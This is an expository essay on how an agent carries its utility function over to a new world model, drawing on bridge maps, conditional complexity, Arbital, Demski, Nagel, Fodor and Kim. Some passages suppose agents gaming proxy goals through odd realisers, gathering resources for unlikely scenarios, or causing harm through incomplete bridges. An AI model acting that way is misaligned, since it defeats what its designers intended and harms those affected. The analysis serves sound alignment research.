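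A realistic agent also wouldn't plan everything in the most detailed model. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, so it has to get from a coarse plan to a detailed state. This is a better argument for having ψ, but it doesn't justify counting all of K(new|old). Someone who heats a room to 20 °C doesn't specify the motion of each molecule, because the heater supplies energy and collisions between molecules determine their motions. In the box, the agent could choose among the lists with 50 ups by tossing coins, without knowing the 96 bits in advance.

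The choice of realiser does matter when the easiest one is unlike those the programmers had in mind. Suppose they wanted a room at 20 °C and φ computes the average temperature. A room with one half at −20 °C and the other at 60 °C has the right average. This would almost never happen by chance, but an agent that is indifferent among realisers might produce it because it needs fewer fans.

K(s|φ(s)), the length of the shortest program that produces the new state from its old description, can help to detect such cases. It is about 96 bits for a typical list with 50 ups, but only a small constant for the list in which the first 50 particles are up and the rest are down. An unusually low value therefore marks an unusual realiser, whereas a low information distance is a good sign. The low value is only a warning, since a list that alternates between up and down is just as unusual and may be harmless.

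### Fitting the new physics into the old model

An agent might avoid needing a bridge by keeping its old model and explaining the new evidence in the old terms. An agent that considers only universes of classical atoms does this when it attributes the results of its quantum experiments to a giant computer made of atoms. It never changes models, because its beliefs and utility function both refer to atoms throughout.

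The agent prefers short hypotheses that fit its observations. If a hypothesis describes an atomic universe without the computer, the results of quantum experiments are coincidences, and each one takes extra bits to specify. The computer and its program have to be specified only once. If each result adds a tenth of a bit and the computer takes 100,000 bits, the hypothesis with the computer becomes shorter after a million results.

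This search runs in the wrong direction for translating utilities, because the agent is looking for a short description of the new evidence in old terms, which is the direction of K(new|old). If atoms can form a universal computer, such a description always exists, and it is at most a constant longer than the best description in any other terms, as with two programming languages. So a short description of the new physics in terms of atoms isn't evidence that "carbon atom" or "diamond" corresponds to anything in the new physics.

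Under this hypothesis, U applies to the atoms of the supposed computer and to whatever lies outside it. A diamond on the agent's table is a pattern in the computer's memory, and U ignores it unless the memory happens to contain carbon atoms bonded to four others. It isn't obvious how the agent would make diamond outside the computer, where its influence is small. It may still act, though, because an agent that cares only about an unlikely situation has reason to gather resources in case that situation is real.

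We can describe the same failure as one of belief or of value. As long as no action changes how probable quark universes are, an agent that gives them zero probability acts exactly like one that believes in them but assigns them all the same utility. They add nothing to the expected utility of any action for the first agent, and the same amount to every action for the second. So the atom-only agent behaves as if it cared only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

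The simulation can even pass the one-way condition. Suppose a map sends each quantum state to the state of a computer that stores it. The condition holds if the computer updates that state in real time and sends the agent's webcam the same pictures. But the map does not reproduce the agent's old records. Where records from before the quantum experiments describe a diamond on the table, the six-proton bridge does too, while the simulation describes computer hardware. A bridge therefore has to reproduce both the predictions and the old records from situations where the old model worked.

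### Rescuing the utility function

An agent with a better range of hypotheses would accept quantum physics and then have to decide what to do with a utility function written for atoms. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something we value turns out to consist of other things, we should value those things in the same way.

In the example, a species values warmth in the world for its own sake, and its scientists discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Its members could conclude that warmth consists of moving particles and that warm water is as warm as ever. This conclusion rescues the utility function, so if they preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery, they still do. Or they could conclude that heat does not exist, only moving particles, and that nothing is worth having any more.

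The principle concerns what we should value, and the physics doesn't settle it. Arbital points out that an agent that no longer cares about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values disordered kinetic energy. Someone still confused could become either, so they can't choose between the two on grounds of consistency. Complexity doesn't help either, since the simplest utility function gives every state the same value. The argument for rescue is that most people would find it senseless to end up valuing nothing because their concepts weren't fundamental.

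Carrying values over to a new world model is harder when an old concept covers two different things. A species might have used "warmth" for both chilli peppers and fireplaces. By default, both physical kinds inherit the value placed on warmth. But learning that the two have little in common might change how people feel about one of them, just as discovering neutrons might change what we count as diamond.

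### Old concepts with no counterpart

Sometimes the old model contains something that the new one doesn't, although the new model is richer in other ways. Suppose the old description of the 100-particle box records the first half of the particles and also 50 random bits about spirits, and the new one lists all the particles. Ignoring constants, K(old|new) and K(new|old) are both 50 bits, so the information distance is 50. If we remove the spirits from the old description, K(old|new) falls to zero, while K(new|old) and the distance stay at 50. Only K(old|new) shows the lost concept here, because the distance is the larger of the two complexities and the detail added by the new model already makes it 50.

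The missing concept may have been a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* contrasts reduction, which usually keeps the old entity and explains it, with replacement. When chemists adopted the oxygen theory of combustion, they dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly released. A bridge between the two theories does not need to find the nearest equivalent of phlogiston.

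Suppose the warmth-loving species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that this fluid was what made warmth good. An agent that had to find the closest match to caloric might choose electricity. It could also give up on warmth. Arbital suggests a third option, going back to the feelings the species had about warmth before it adopted the false theory and building the bridge from those. For this, the agent needs a record of how the concept came about as well as the old model's definition. It must also be able to reject every candidate, because the two-part score always ranks some bridge first, even if all of them are bad.

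Two models can fail to match even when both are correct. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) argues that psychology or economics may group things in ways that cut across the categories of physics. Imagine 1,000 objects, each made of either metal or paper and each either money or not, with no connection between the two properties. One model records the material and the other records which objects are money. Both are correct, yet the conditional complexity of each given the other is about 1,000 bits. An agent that replaced the second model with the first would lose the concept of money. It should keep both, or move to a model that contains the facts on which money depends, such as what people accept as payment.

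### Preferences over events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Demski (2020) rejects an assumption behind much of this, that a world is a complete physical configuration and utility is a computable function of it. Under that assumption, if the world consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. Demski argues that we can instead start from what the agent thinks about, where tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from its experience.

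In the framework he uses, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the agent assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "there is a diamond on the table". It doesn't need to assume that any event describes the world completely. If an event A splits into A₁ and A₂, the values have to satisfy

U(A) = P(A₁|A) U(A₁) + P(A₂|A) U(A₂).

Suppose a diamond is worth 10, and the agent then learns that diamonds come in a light and a heavy form, with a tenth of them heavy. It can value both forms at 10. If it decides that heavy diamonds are worthless, it can either lower the value of "a diamond" to 9 or raise the value of a light diamond to about 11.1. All of these choices satisfy the equation, so the framework allows the agent to learn new physics before it decides what the new distinctions are worth, but doesn't determine those values.

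Values on events also don't have to come from a computable function. Suppose the agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the whole history would run forever if the agent never pressed the button. An agent that assigns probabilities to events can instead estimate the probability that it will ever press the button and revise it each day. It could also estimate the probability that a bridge program that hasn't halted yet will ever halt.

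A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that the change of model is a real problem but thought the framework offers only a hint of a solution. The framework doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms events, or how the values of those events should change as evidence comes in. The reviewer also doubted the point about computability, because if the agent presses the button on day n exactly when a randomly chosen program halts after n steps, no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed.

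On Demski's view, the agent does not need to rewrite U in terms of fundamental states. It still has to work out how probable "there is a diamond on the table" is, given a state of quantum fields. A probabilistic φ from new to old gives this probability. His view therefore supports one-way recovery of the old concept.

### Must bridge laws hold in both directions?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question since Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel held that one theory reduces to another if we can derive the first theory's laws from the second's. Thermodynamics contains the term "temperature", which statistical mechanics lacks, so deriving one from the other requires extra statements, called bridge laws, to link the two vocabularies.

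*Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook reading, in which each old concept F needs a new concept P such that a thing is F if and only if it is P. It is less clear whether Nagel required this. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports the two-way reading as the most common, but Jaegwon Kim denies that the model requires it in general. According to *Reduction* (2015), an encyclopedia entry, Nagel allowed one-way laws.

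The map from new to old seems to be too little because deriving old laws from new ones uses both directions. To derive the old law "S₁ brings about S₂" from the new law "P₁ brings about P₂", we have to get from S₁ to P₁ (old to new) and then from P₂ to S₂ (new to old). But translating a utility uses only the map from new to old, because the agent starts with a new state.

Fodor objects that two-way laws between the natural categories of two sciences are too strong a requirement. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. A monetary exchange may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. If these had a physical category in common, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He would allow a bridge statement that an event is a monetary exchange if and only if it belongs to one of the physical categories P₁, P₂ and so on, but such a statement can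 be true without being a law of nature.

A bridge φ already has this form, because it returns one old state for every new state. The count in the box is therefore 50 if and only if the list is one of 10^29 possibilities. A short program that adds up the bits can replace the table of those possibilities. For money, a program that classified objects by material alone might need an enormous table, but one that tested how people use the objects could be much shorter. Fodor's argument therefore supports a map from new to old, and gives a reason to expect K(φ) to be large if we describe the realisers in the wrong terms.

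The two directions of "if and only if" also differ from the two directions of conditional complexity. If the count is 50, we can infer that the list has 50 ups but not which particles they are, so K(new|old) is still large. An argument for two-way bridge laws therefore doesn't justify using the symmetric information distance.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that a bridge between physical and mental states needs physical conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient. Human, reptile and Martian brains might produce pain by different physical means, and some philosophers had responded by requiring only that each physical state be sufficient for pain. Kim objects that engineers who build a system with a certain psychology have to control both when each mental state occurs and when it doesn't, which sufficient conditions alone don't allow.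 He keeps the two-way law but restricts it to one type of structure at a time, such as human brains.

An agent whose utility function penalises pain could cause pain in reptiles without losing utility if its only rule is "this state of a human brain is pain". A complete φ also has to return "pain" or "no pain" for reptiles, so it is stronger than a collection of one-way rules. Kim's argument supports making φ complete, but it doesn't require the agent to recover the state of a brain from the word "pain".

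Completeness doesn't guarantee that φ is right in unfamiliar cases, as Kim's example of jade shows. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the green jade we have examined is jadeite, it gives us no reason to expect nephrite to be green. Similarly, a bridge for pain that fits every human record may have no support for Martians. Kim concludes that psychology would split into separate theories for separate structures. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, replies that a psychological category can be scientific even if its realisers vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds that some reductionists doubt the premise that one mental state has many physical forms.

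Separate theories create a further difficulty, which Pober (2022) calls the generality problem. On such theories, human pain reduces to one physical type and dog pain to another, so each reduction is only local. An agent with only local bridges has no bridge for a new kind of creature and would have to infer one from what the known cases have in common.

A two-way law can be true even though the two things it connects are different. *Reduction* describes an objection by the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, who used the Wiedemann-Franz law as his example. The law relates how well a material conducts heat to how well it conducts electricity, but this correlation doesn't reduce one property to the other. Light waves, in contrast, are electromagnetic waves. An agent that valued good conductors of heat could use a bridge that measured only electrical conductivity, and the bridge might fit every record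 the agent had. The agent's own plans could then lead it to make a material in which the correlation fails.
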